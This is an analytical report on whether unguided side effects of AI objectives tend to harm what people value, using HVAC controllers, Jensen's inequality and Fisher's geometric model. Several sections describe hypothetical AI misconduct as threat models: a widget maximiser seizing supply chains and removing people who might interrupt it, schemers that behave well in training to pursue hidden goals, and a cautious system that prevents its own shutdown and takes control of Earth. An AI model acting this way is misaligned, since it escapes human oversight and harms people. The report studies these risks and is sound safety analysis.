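# Why random changes to the things people care about tend to be harmful

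## The claim and the argument it supports

The claim that random changes to the things people care about tend to be harmful is a premise in a common argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an often-quoted short version of that argument in an Edge.org debate over *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by fellow computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier thought that fear of autonomous algorithms distracts people from the hardware that does the damage, such as a cheap drone that can kill. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, focused on the algorithm's goal. He wrote that if a system can affect many variables but its goal depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those, the outcome may be very bad for them. He compared this to the stories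 of the genie and King Midas, in which people get what they asked for and not what they wanted.

The *objective* is the quantity that designers build or train a system to increase. A *valued variable* is a measurable feature of the world whose level matters to people, such as air temperature, trust or life expectancy, and its *setting* is its level at a given time. An *omitted variable* is a valued variable that the objective leaves out.

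Russell's remark contains two premises. The movement premise is that a system pursuing its objective will shift the omitted variables, often a long way. The harm premise is that shifting them is bad for people. The movement premise is about how machines behave. This report examines the harm premise, which depends on how good things already are in the world. Someone could accept everything Russell wrote about extreme values and still ask why they should be bad, since some extreme values, such as a murder rate of zero, are good.

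### A controller that only saves energy

If the owners of an office train the controller for its heating, ventilation and lighting only to cut energy use, the easiest way for it to score well in January is to turn everything off. The office gets cold and dark, and carbon dioxide from people's breath builds up because no fan brings in fresh air. Temperature, air quality and light are the omitted variables, and the controller makes them worse only because doing so saves energy.

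Real designs sit closer to this than one might think. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), a study of home heating and cooling, the reward (the score that the learning system maximises) has this form, leaving aside two scaling constants:

reward = −ω × energy − (1 − ω) × discomfort

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. Discomfort is zero while a room stays between 20 and 26 °C, and it grows by the same amount for each degree outside that band. When ω is 1, the discomfort term vanishes, which leaves the single-objective controller from the example. At lower weights, the controller takes temperature into account but still omits humidity and air movement, because the test set-up had no sensors for them.

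The learning system in *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) sets the ventilation rate, but its reward covers only heating and cooling energy and thermal discomfort. Air quality is therefore an omitted variable that the system directly controls. From the formula alone, one would expect the system to cut ventilation in cold weather, when fresh air has to be heated, and to raise it on mild days, when outdoor air can replace mechanical cooling. Air quality would change in both cases, as the movement premise requires, but it would get worse only in cold weather, so the harm premise would hold only then.

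Engineers can guard against the problem when they foresee it. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of building controllers, describes a design whose reward depends only on how close the temperature is to 22 °C. A fixed rule outside the learning system overrides any action that would push indoor carbon dioxide above 1000 parts per million. This works because someone thought of carbon dioxide, but it's much harder to think of everything. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that human preferences are difficult to encode precisely and differ between individuals and cultures. The reference entry *Low impact* adds that a list of dangerous variables can fail once a system gains the ability to affect new things.

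The harm premise matters most for variables that nobody listed, because it gives engineers a reason to presume, before anyone has looked, that changes to those variables will tend to be harmful. If a variable is on somebody's list, engineers can check what the system does to it and don't need a general theory of random changes.

### How far the omitted variables move

Russell was right to hedge his claim with "often". The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* calls the movement premise "not immediately obvious" and tests it on a system that makes widgets. The system can make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by producing them efficiently, 30 by inventing new methods, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, or vastly more by taking over the world. If its objective is to make as many as possible, taking over the world scores best, and hardly any variable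 would keep its setting. But if the objective is to make 15, efficient production seems to be enough, and the system has little reason to disturb anything else.

The post goes on to argue that a modest target gives less protection than it appears to. Suppose the score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, so that the system loses points for missing the target in either direction. Accidents happen, so v varies from one run to the next, and the expected score works out as:

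−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

An ordinarily competent system brings the average to 15, which reduces the right-hand term to zero. The variance term remains, so the system can keep improving its score by making the output more certain. Adding spare capacity helps, as does controlling the supply chain and, eventually, getting rid of people who might interrupt production. This reasoning is sound, but only for systems that have those options, and an office thermostat does not. How far omitted variables move therefore depends on the objective and on how much the system can do. Later mathematical work describes conditions under which omitted attributes fall to their minimum.

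### The claim in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In AI safety, the harm premise goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set out five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. One is how to avoid negative side effects. A *side effect* is a change that a system causes but is not part of its objective. The paper's example is a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and since the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can write a penalty for every possible kind of damage. A system with a narrow objective might cause major disruption to gain a tiny advantage at its task.

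The vase example repeats the movement premise, but Amodei and colleagues then added a reason to expect the disruption to be bad. They wrote that side effects should be "negative on average" because they tend to push the surroundings away from the status quo, the state of the world before the change, which may reflect human preferences. A few paragraphs later they made the stronger claim that the environment is "already pretty good" by human standards and that "a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good". They proposed making the machine uncertain about its own reward and giving it a prior assumption that random changes are more often bad than good, so that it would have an incentive to avoid large effects. They listed as a difficulty that someone would still have to choose the baseline from which to count changes.

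The paper doesn't measure or prove any of this, but Amodei and colleagues hardly needed to. They wanted a reason to design systems that prefer small side effects to large ones, and a mild tendency towards harm is reason enough. Arguments that go from side effects to catastrophe rely much more heavily on the same few sentences. The word "may" in "may reflect human preferences" then becomes important, because if the status quo doesn't reflect those preferences, this reason to expect harm no longer applies.

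Amodei and colleagues also used "side effect" as a neutral term. They wrote that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes, and that what people really want to avoid is harm to others' interests. The neutral definition matters because counting only harmful changes as side effects would make the harm premise true by definition, and it could then no longer support an argument about what machines will do to the world.

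### Frequency, average and magnitude

The paper's short statements contain more than one claim. "Negative on average" concerns the sum of gains and losses. "More likely to be bad than good" concerns how many changes do harm, whatever their size. "More likely to be very bad than very good" sets small changes aside and compares large losses with large gains. Three versions of the harm premise are worth keeping apart:

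- **Frequency:** most of the possible changes make things worse.
- **Average:** the expected result, with gains counted against losses, is a loss.
- **Magnitude:** the worst losses are bigger than the best gains.

People tend to confuse these claims, perhaps because they are so often true together, but one can be true without another. Each row of the table below describes ten equally likely changes to some variable, scored in invented points of value.

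| Ten equally likely changes | Share that do harm | Average change | Worst loss and best gain | Version that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven lose 1 point, three gain 5 | 70% | +0.8 | 1 and 5 | Frequency only |
| Four lose 5 points, five gain 1, one gains 6 | 40% | −0.9 | 5 and 6 | Average only |
| One loses 10 points, nine gain 2 | 10% | +0.8 | 10 and 2 | Magnitude only |

A fund that backs risky start-ups can make money even if most of its bets fail, when each failure loses 1 and each success gains 5. The frequency version alone is therefore a weak reason for alarm about unguided machines. Somebody deciding whether to let a system run, and willing to trade gains against losses, needs to know the average outcome. The magnitude version matters most when a loss is permanent. A person might reasonably refuse a gamble with nine chances in ten of gaining 2 points if nobody could recover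 from the tenth outcome, even though the average is positive. Whether to refuse depends on one's attitude to risk, so a table of this kind can't settle it.

Popular statements of the claim often go further than any of the three versions. The forum post *Changes to an optimised thing make it worse* says that if a thing has already been improved, "any effects of the changes you haven't planned will make it worse". This is the frequency version with the share of harmful changes set at 100 percent. Taken literally, it holds only for a thing that is already as good as it can be, just as every step from the top of a mountain leads down. The post itself says only that most steps lead down when the starting point is half a step from the top.

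### What the full argument needs

The argument that an omitted variable leads to a harmful result depends on four assumptions about the change and the variable.

The change has to be *unguided*, meaning that nobody chose its direction by considering what people want for that variable. The energy-saving controller changes air quality in this way. The presumption of harm doesn't apply when an engineer installs a better filter, because the engineer chose that change to improve the air.

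The change also has to be large enough for people to notice. *Low impact* points out that every event has some effect on every later event. The twitch of a thumb sends out tiny gravitational ripples that will eventually move atoms on the far side of the galaxy. If such effects count, nearly all side effects are harmless. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by the project AI Impacts, includes the argument that AI will have very large impacts and that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. The list gives two replies. The first is that producing electricity has a large impact compared with stopping, yet nobody treats power companies as a threat to human existence for that reason. The second is that tiny acts can have large consequences, as in the butterfly effect, so the argument might also count against ever leaving the house.

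Both replies are fair if "large" is used loosely. They are weaker if it describes how far a valued variable ends up from its present setting. Power companies make an enormous difference to daily life, but much of that difference comes from keeping rooms as warm and bright as people like. The controller that switches everything off affects the world less than power companies do, but it moves the office temperature further from its present setting.

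The present setting also has to be good. If the boiler is broken and the office is at 9 °C, a random change of temperature has a decent chance of being welcome. *Changes to an optimised thing make it worse* argues its case with the story of a traveller who tries to repair a watch on an alien planet. He takes out a spring that seems to cause an error and sands an uneven disk until it is round. But the spring compensated for the heat of the day, and the uneven disk tracked the planet's elliptical orbit. The story is persuasive because a watchmaker had fitted each part to a purpose. It doesn't show whether anything comparable has fitted the level of trust in a society, or the length of a human life, to what people want.

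Finally, value has to fall as a variable moves away from its present setting, which isn't guaranteed just because that setting is good. In the home heating study, the discomfort penalty is zero anywhere from 20 to 26 °C, so a shift from 22 to 25 °C adds no penalty, but a shift from 22 to 35 °C adds a large one. The wider a variable's comfortable band, the more it can be changed carelessly without harm. The fragility of value thesis is that a future optimised for a slightly wrong account of human values would lose most of its value. This assumes a much steeper drop than the harm premise does.

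If a setting were the best one possible and every change made it worse, the frequency, average and magnitude versions of the claim would all be true. Few real settings are like that. In an office at 21 °C whose staff would prefer 23 °C, a small increase in temperature is an improvement, so some versions of the claim can be true while others are false.

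## What counts as an unguided change

The harm premise says that random changes tend to be bad, and "random" can mean at least three things. A change is *uniform* if every possible state is equally likely to come next, as with the balls in a lottery machine. It is *independent* if its direction has nothing to do with what people want, even though some states may be more likely than others. It is a *by-product* if it happens to one variable while a system pursues a goal that concerns another, as with the energy-saving controller's effect on carbon dioxide. The worry about machines is mostly about by-products, but statistics about how few possible states are good describe uniform changes.

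### What biologists mean by "random"

When biologists call genetic mutations random, they don't mean that all mutations are equally likely. *Evolutionary Chance Mutation* (Merlin 2010) explains that biologists have known since the 1920s that some genes mutate much more often than others. Later work found sites in the genome that mutate at least ten times as often as the rest. Ultraviolet light tends to alter stretches of DNA where thymine, one of the four DNA bases, is repeated.

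Biologists deny that mutations are directed toward what the organism needs. Heat causes mutations, but those mutations don't tend to make the organism better at coping with heat. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück exposed bacteria to a virus and concluded from the statistical distribution of resistant cells that the resistance had arisen before the exposure. A post in the forum thread *Perry Marshall* compares mutation to the dice game craps. Two dice come up 7 much more often than 2, but betting on 2 doesn't make it more likely.

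Independence is harder to define than the dice suggest, because it can concern causes or correlations. Wagner (2012) quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober, who calls mutations random in the sense that they do not arise *because* they would be beneficial. That definition is about causes, so mutations could still be correlated with benefit. Merlin discusses a strain of bacteria that can't make the nutrient leucine because one of its genes is faulty. When the bacteria run short of leucine, they switch on the group of genes that includes the faulty one, and the mutation rate rises in just that stretch of DNA. A mutation that repairs the gene therefore becomes more likely when and where it would help.

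Some biologists took this as a sign that organisms direct their own mutations. Merlin thinks it more plausible that switching on the genes exposes the DNA to damage, and that the extra mutations are a by-product. On her definition, a mutation is directed only if it is more probable where it helps than where it doesn't, and clearly more probable than harmful or neutral mutations in the same environment. Mutations in exposed DNA can meet the first condition without meeting the second, since harmful and neutral mutations become more common too. *The Philosophy of Evolutionary Theory* similarly argues that a rise in starving microbes' mutation rates doesn't show that anything guides the mutations.

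Independence also doesn't make a change harmful. Merlin reports that mid-century biologists expected helpful mutations to be more probable than harmful ones when a population was badly adapted to new conditions, although the biologist Ronald Fisher had shown that large changes are less likely to help than small ones. Mutations were just as random in a badly adapted population as in a well adapted one, but the badly adapted population had more room for improvement. Anyone who argues that changes are harmful because they are independent therefore still has to show that present settings are good.

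### How to count possible changes

The claim that most possible changes are harmful doesn't avoid this problem, because the result depends on how we count the changes. A natural method is the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) shows how the principle of indifference goes wrong, using the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2. But a cube has a side under half a foot exactly when each face is under a quarter of a square foot, so if all face areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. The principle gives no reason to pick one of these answers over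 the others.

Valued variables have the same problem. Suppose the fine dust in an office's air stands at 20 micrograms per cubic metre, that it could end up anywhere between 1 and 100, and that less dust is always better. A change does harm if it takes the level above 20. On a linear scale, where equal amounts count as equal distances, the share of harmful changes is:

(100 − 20) / (100 − 1) ≈ 81%

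On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios count as equal distances, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 20 to 40. The share is then:

log(100 / 20) / log(100 / 1) ≈ 35%

So most possible changes are harmful on one scale and most are beneficial on the other. Either scale can be suitable, depending on what is changing the dust level. The linear scale suits a machine that sheds a fixed amount of dust each hour, since the level changes by equal amounts, while the logarithmic scale suits filters that each remove a fixed proportion of the dust, since the level changes by equal ratios. Choosing a scale therefore requires information about the cause of the change, which the principle of indifference was supposed to make unnecessary.

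The average version of the harm premise holds up a little better in this example. If harm rises in proportion to the dust, the average change is harmful when the average level after it is above the starting level of 20. That average is 50.5 on the linear scale and (100 − 1) / ln(100), or about 21.5, on the logarithmic one. On the logarithmic scale, about two changes in three are improvements, but the average change is slightly harmful because the level can rise by 80 and fall by only 19. If the office had started at 25, the average change on that scale would have been an improvement.

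Sometimes the choice of scale hardly affects the share of possible changes that are improvements. Suppose a room at 22 °C could end up anywhere from −10 to 50 °C, and only a temperature between 22 and 24 °C would be an improvement. About 3.3 percent of possible changes are improvements on both a linear scale and a logarithmic scale of absolute temperature. It is therefore fairly safe to say that most possible changes to room temperature are harmful. That claim is much less safe for variables that can differ by a factor of a hundred, such as incomes or pollution levels, unless the present setting is very close to the best.

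The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to repair the principle of indifference by proposing that equivalent versions of a problem should get the same probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this sometimes singles out one answer. The original principle also works well in simple cases, such as guessing which of three doors hides a prize. But changes to a society look more like the cube factory, since there's no obvious list of equal options.

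### The dispute over counting arguments

AI researchers have argued at length about this kind of reasoning, though mostly about the goals an AI might acquire and not about the changes it might cause. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* applies it to *schemers*, which are AI systems that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. The argument is that a system that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals, while a very wide range of goals could lead a system to scheme. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith found a "hazy" version more compelling, which says that the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight because there are lots of ways to end up with one.

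Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay on the AI Optimists blog. A neural network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to learn the real pattern, so by the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that overfit. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of input-output tables that agree with those 992 answers has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of the tables are wrong on nearly every other problem. Yet the network learned to solve problems it hadn't seen.

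Networks can represent the bad solutions, as Belrose and Pope show with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks got nearly all of their training examples right but scored below 53 percent on new ones, when guessing would score 50. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5 percent, even though the bad networks had similar internal settings. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference for the failed prediction, and conclude that it can't support predictions about an AI's goals either.

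Some readers replied that the parody's mistake is to count input-output tables instead of settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training adjusts these parameters, and more settings produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour, so anyone who counts settings should expect networks to learn real patterns. On this view, counting is still a reason to worry about an AI's goals, because helpfulness is only one of the very many goals it might have.

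A critic of that reply asked what counting the possibilities adds once each one is weighted by its simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1000 tosses, one can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible guess at its bias is wrong. Defenders of counting answered that every such argument needs some weighting, and that misaligned goals outweigh the rest on any weighting they find reasonable. This may be true, but it's a claim about how training works, and the number of possible misaligned goals doesn't establish it.

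*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. It compares choosing what to count to choosing a map projection, which can make Greenland look almost as large as Africa. A commenter on the post objected that friendly goals would occupy a tiny fraction of almost any space of possibilities. The author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave the example of legs. Of all the sets of DNA that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, but it isn't hard to create a selection process that repeatedly produces legs. The author accepted that counting should provide some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train systems.

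The disagreement is narrower than the title of Belrose and Pope's essay suggests. Belrose defended "no evidence" as a fair way to describe a negligible amount of evidence. A supporter of the hazy version of the counting argument can also say that someone who knew nothing about neural networks would have been right to take overfitting seriously, even though it turned out to be a poor prediction. The parody shows that "more numerous" doesn't by itself imply "more likely", but it doesn't show that training will give an AI good goals.

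That objection also applies to changes in the world. Most possible arrangements of the matter in an office are rubble, but a heating controller doesn't choose an arrangement at random, so this fact is little help in predicting what it will do. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, points out that creationists reason from the same kind of proportion when they argue that working proteins are too small a fraction of possible proteins to be found at random. Evolution doesn't have to search all possible proteins, because it builds on ones that already work. Similarly, most changes to an office start from the office as it is, and many leave most of it alone.

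Belrose and Pope's reassurance about AI goals doesn't apply as easily to variables that an objective omits. Networks learn to add because training rewards correct sums, and the pattern they learn extends to new sums. But an objective gives no reward for keeping an omitted variable at a good level. Someone can therefore consistently reject the counting argument about AI goals and still worry about air quality under an energy-saving controller. That worry has to be based on what the controller does to the air, not on how many ways air can be bad.

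### By-products have a direction

A by-product counts as unguided, but it needn't be statistically independent of what people want. In the leucine-starved bacteria, the by-product happens to favour the organism, but a by-product can just as easily work against someone's interests repeatedly.

The direction in which a variable changes depends on whether it competes with the objective for resources or improves along with it. The energy-saving controller that leaves the office cold in January would leave it hot in a heatwave, since cooling uses energy too. People predictably dislike both results, because the owners were using energy to keep the office comfortable, and a controller that only cuts energy use takes that comfort away. It also switches off the fans, which makes the office quieter, and most people would welcome that.

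For this reason, it is more useful to ask which omitted variables the objective pushes the wrong way, and how much people care about them. Asking what share of all possible temperatures would be worse than the present one makes little sense, because the controller won't sample from them. An engineer who knows how the building works can often answer the more useful question without running the system. For a powerful system with many options, that question may be very hard to answer in advance, and one might then treat the direction as unknown. But the engineer's uncertainty doesn't mean that the system will push some variables up and others down in equal measure, or that its effects will cancel out.

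This also affects how far variables move. Suppose a variable takes 100 steps of one unit each. If each step is equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, many steps cancel and the variable typically ends up about √100 = 10 units from where it began. If every step goes the same way because each one raises the system's score, it ends up 100 units away. A by-product can therefore do far more harm or good than independent noise of the same strength. The 100-unit figure assumes that the direction stays the same, but a system that cuts ventilation in cold weather and raises it on mild days keeps reversing its own effect.

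### How far a system would go

A modest objective may not keep by-products small. The main reason to think so is Stuart Armstrong's argument that a system with a target of 15 widgets can keep raising its score by making its output more certain. In effect, the system has a second goal of making its output vary unusually little. The same is true for any score that peaks at 15 and falls away on both sides, because such a score penalises spread.

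This example uses invented numbers to show how strong the incentive is. When a system's average output is on target, Armstrong's formula gives it an expected score of minus the variance, the square of the standard deviation (a measure of how far output typically strays from its average). If the standard deviation is 2 widgets, the expected score is −4. A spare machine that cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 raises the score to −0.25, a gain of 3.75. Controlling the whole supply chain might cut it further to 0.1, which would raise the score to −0.01, a gain of only 0.24.

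A system that only maximizes its score will still take the extra 0.24 if it can. But if the designer deducts even half a point for seizing control of a supply chain, the system scores higher by stopping at the spare machine. Armstrong's argument shows that a modest target doesn't guarantee modest behavior. It doesn't show that the incentive to take control is strong, and a fairly small penalty could outweigh it. The designer has to think of adding that penalty, though, and it may not deter a system that has easy ways of taking control.

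The forum post *AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes Russell's claim that unconstrained variables often go to extreme values. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across a wide range of tasks.) The post argues that this is likely only when a system knows its environment perfectly, and that uncertainty would make it more cautious. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible over the whole future of the universe has to consider that there may be physics it doesn't understand, or rivals that would notice a large project and destroy it. It would do better to learn more first and avoid steps it can't undo.

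The reasoning behind this is sound but has limits. Suppose a plan has a 90 percent chance of producing 100 units and otherwise produces nothing. Acting at once is worth 90 units on average. Studying the plan first lowers the value of either outcome by 2 units but reveals whether the plan would work, and if it wouldn't, the system can use a safer plan worth 60 units. Studying first is then worth 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 58 = 94 units, so the system should wait. But if the plan has a 99 percent chance of working, acting at once is worth 99 units and studying first is worth 97.6. According to the post, a system might judge the dangers so improbable that it goes ahead.

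A more serious difficulty is that this calculation leaves out human interests. The system protects its own future options, and people benefit only where their interests happen to coincide with those options. The post concedes that caution probably wouldn't make human survival more likely, because a system might store everyone's DNA and then treat killing them as reversible.

Commenters added that caution could itself require large changes. One said that a system guarding against dangers in distant space might build a better telescope than humans have, which could take a sizable share of Earth's resources, and would make sure that nobody could shut it down in the meantime. This leads back to Armstrong's argument, because a system can deal with uncertainty by controlling its cause as well as by waiting. Another commenter noted that unbreakable control over Earth isn't extreme by cosmic standards,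 and that a strong enough system could establish it without killing anyone. Such a system might be cautious by its own measure and still greatly change the variables people care about.

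## The mathematics of moving away from a good setting

Suppose that the people in an office like a temperature of 21 °C best, and that their discomfort grows with the square of the distance from it. A *value function* is a formula that gives every possible setting a score. Here it is:

value = −(T − 21)²

where T is the temperature in °C. A room at 21 °C scores 0, a room at 20 °C scores −1 and a room at 5 °C scores −256. The table shows what happens when an unguided change is equally likely to warm or cool the room by a given amount.

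| Starting temperature | Size of change | Effect of warming | Effect of cooling | Share that do harm | Average change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 1 °C | +1 | −3 | 50% | −1 |
| 20 °C | 5 °C | −15 | −35 | 100% | −25 |
| 5 °C | 5 °C | +135 | −185 | 50% | −25 |

At 20 °C, a change of 5 degrees always does harm, because even the warmer result, 25 °C, is further from 21 °C than the room was at the start. At 5 °C, the same change helps half the time, yet the average loss is still 25 points. A change of h degrees alters the value by:

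2(21 − T)h − h²

The left-hand term depends on the starting temperature, but it averages to zero when warming and cooling are equally likely. That leaves an average loss of h², whatever the starting temperature.

The share of changes that are harmful depends on the starting point. A change towards 21 °C is harmful only if it is more than twice the distance to 21 °C, so the limit is 2 degrees for a room at 20 °C and 32 degrees for a room at 5 °C. With this value function, the average harm comes from the shape of the curve, but harmful changes are more frequent when the starting temperature is close to 21 °C relative to the size of the change.

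Deliberate corrections can overshoot too. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (Ridenhour, 2026) shows that repeated corrections on a curve of this shape settle at the best setting only if each one is less than twice the remaining distance. A controller that always corrected by 2.2 times the error would take the room from 20 °C to 22.2 °C, then about 19.6 °C, then 22.7 °C, and the swings would keep growing.

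### Why the average change is a loss

A value function is *concave* if, from any starting point, a step in one direction never gains more than an equal step in the opposite direction loses. The temperature function is concave. At 5 °C, for example, warming by 5 degrees gains 135 points, while cooling by 5 degrees loses 185.

*Jensen's inequality*, a standard theorem, extends this from pairs of equal steps to any set of possible changes that average out to zero. For a concave value function V:

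average of V(T + change) ≤ V(T)

On a concave curve, changes that average zero can't raise the average value above the starting value, because the curve never rises above its tangent, the straight line that touches it at the starting point. Along that line, such changes would leave the average equal to the starting value.

A second formula estimates the size of the loss. For a smooth value function and a small change h:

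V(T + h) ≈ V(T) + slope × h + ½ × curvature × h²

The curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes, and it is negative where the curve bends downwards. If the changes average zero, the slope term drops out and the average of h² is the variance, so:

average change in value ≈ ½ × curvature × variance

The temperature function has a curvature of −2 everywhere, so the average loss equals the variance, which is 25 for changes of 5 degrees up or down. The formula is exact here because the function is quadratic.

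Random changes can do harm on average even when there is no best setting. Suppose the value of an income is its natural logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same amount. More income is always better, and a random change that is equally likely to raise or lower income by the same amount helps half the time at any level. But if an income of 100 becomes 110 or 90 with equal probability, the average loss of value is the same as from a guaranteed pay cut of 0.5 percent. If it becomes 150 or 50, the equivalent pay cut is about 13 percent.

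Jensen's inequality does require the changes to average zero, and by-products often don't. Suppose waste heat from a machine warms the room by 2 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The average change in value is then:

2(21 − T) × 2 − 2² − 5²

This is a gain of 35 points at 5 °C and a loss of 25 at 20 °C. At 5 °C, the benefit of drifting in the right direction outweighs the harm from variability. Near 21 °C the curve is almost flat, so even a drift in the right direction helps very little. For by-products with a consistent direction, whether the average version of the harm premise holds therefore also depends on the starting point.

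### Many variables at once

People care about much more than temperature. In 1930 Ronald Fisher described a model of adaptation that biologists now call *Fisher's geometric model*. His description took up no more than a page, and biologists made little use of it until the 1990s, according to *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (Tenaillon, 2014).

Fisher treated an organism as a point in a space with one axis for each trait. One point is the best combination of traits, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism a certain distance in a random direction. The same geometry works for an office if the axes are conditions such as temperature, humidity and noise, scaled so that one unit matters equally on every axis.

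Let z be the distance from the present combination to the best one, r the length of the step, and θ the angle between the step and the direction of the best combination. The law of cosines gives the distance after the step:

new distance² = z² + r² − 2zr cos θ

The step helps if the new distance is less than z, which means that r² must be less than 2zr cos θ. Dividing both sides by 2zr gives the condition:

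cos θ > r / 2z

The cosine measures what share of a step goes in the useful direction. It is 1 for a step straight towards the best combination, 0 for a step at right angles and −1 for a step directly away. *The probability of improvement in Fisher's geometric model* (2015) states that, for a step to help, this share must exceed the step's length divided by twice the distance from the best combination. With one variable the cosine can only be 1 or −1, so the condition reduces to the rule for the office, that a step towards 21 °C helps if it is less than twice the distance to 21 °C.

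With three variables, a random direction is equally likely to have any cosine between −1 and 1, so the chance of improvement is ½(1 − r/2z). Discover's *Genetical Theory, chapter 2* explains that Fisher wrote this as ½(1 − r/d), where d = 2z is the diameter of the sphere that contains all the better combinations.

With many variables, most directions are almost at right angles to the useful one. The squared cosines between a direction and the n axes always add up to 1, so each is 1/n on average, and a typical cosine is about 1/√n. For more than about ten variables, the cosines follow a bell curve closely enough to give:

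P = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where P is the chance of improvement and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The next table sets z to 1, so a step of 0.5 is half the distance to the best combination.

| Number of variables | Chance that a step of 0.1 helps | Chance that a step of 0.5 helps | Chance that a step of 1 helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
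| 25 | 40% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 31% | 0.6% | about 3 in 10 million |

The bottom row could describe a society with 100 valued variables, each one notch away from its best setting. A change that moves each variable a tenth of a notch, up or down at random, makes the society better off about three times in ten. If each variable moves half a notch instead, this happens about once in 160 times. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2017) summarises Fisher's result as a rule of thumb that a step has an appreciable chance of helping only if it is shorter than about 1/√n of the distance to the best combination.

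In this model, the chance that a random change helps never rises above one half, however bad the starting point, but it gets close when the step is short compared with the distance to the best setting. Experiments broadly fit this pattern. Tenaillon reports work on viruses that infect bacteria, where up to 20 percent of mutations were beneficial in very unfit strains, while the researchers detected no beneficial mutations in very fit ones. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* describes an experiment that began with six founder strains whose protein-building machinery had defects of differing severity. The descendants of three founders gained a total of 27 mutations in that machinery, and the descendants of the other three gained none. Descendants of less fit founders gained more. This is weaker evidence about random changes, because the researchers could count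 only mutations that had spread through a population.

### What extra variables do to the average

If value is minus the squared distance from the best combination, a step changes it by:

2zr cos θ − r²

The cosine averages zero over all directions, so the average loss is r², regardless of the number of variables or the distance to the best combination. Adding variables only makes the result more predictable, because the standard deviation is 2zr/√n. With z = 1 and a step of 0.5, a single variable gives either a gain of 0.75 or a loss of 1.25. With 100 variables, the loss is 0.25, give or take 0.1, and with 10,000 it is 0.25, give or take 0.01.

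This assumes that the total step stays the same length as variables are added, which is one of two conventions that Hwang and colleagues compare. In the other, each variable moves by its own fixed amount. The total step then grows with √n and the average loss grows with n, so disturbing 100 variables causes 100 times the average loss of disturbing one. Hwang and colleagues think this second convention has more empirical support for mutations. Which convention fits a machine depends on how it causes its side effects. If it takes a fixed sum of money from other services, the total disturbance doesn't grow with the number of services. But the disturbance does grow if the machine gains control of more and more processes and alters each of them.

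The percentages also assume that every direction is equally likely. As *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out, Fisher never discussed how likely each mutation is. He only asked how often a mutation of a given size would help. A by-product that nobody chose may push in the same direction for years, which can do a little good at first and a lot of harm later. Suppose the push has a cosine of 0.1. With 100 variables, only about one random direction in six does as well. With z at 1, the push is beneficial until the total movement reaches 0.2, and it gains at most 0.01 points. By the time the movement reaches 1, it has lost 0.8 points.

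### A test of the forum post about the watch

The April 2026 forum post about the traveller and the alien watch makes several mathematical statements that require different assumptions.

The post is right that every step from the top of a mountain leads down, whatever the length of the step or the number of dimensions, as long as the mountain has a single peak and the summit isn't flat.

Its statement that most steps lead down from a point half a step from the top could have been stronger. If the distance z is half the step r, then r/2z is 1, and no cosine is greater than 1, so no step leads higher. The best available step crosses the summit and ends at the same height on the other side, and every other step ends lower. "Most" is accurate at a full step from the top, where a third of the possible directions lead to higher ground on a mountainside, which has two horizontal dimensions.

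The post next claims that if the mountain curves downwards, a step away from the top does more harm than an equal step towards it does good. It words this in terms of distance from the peak, but the claim makes more sense as one about height, in which case it describes concavity. It doesn't require large steps, many dimensions or a nearby peak, because it is as true of the room at 5 °C as at 20 °C.

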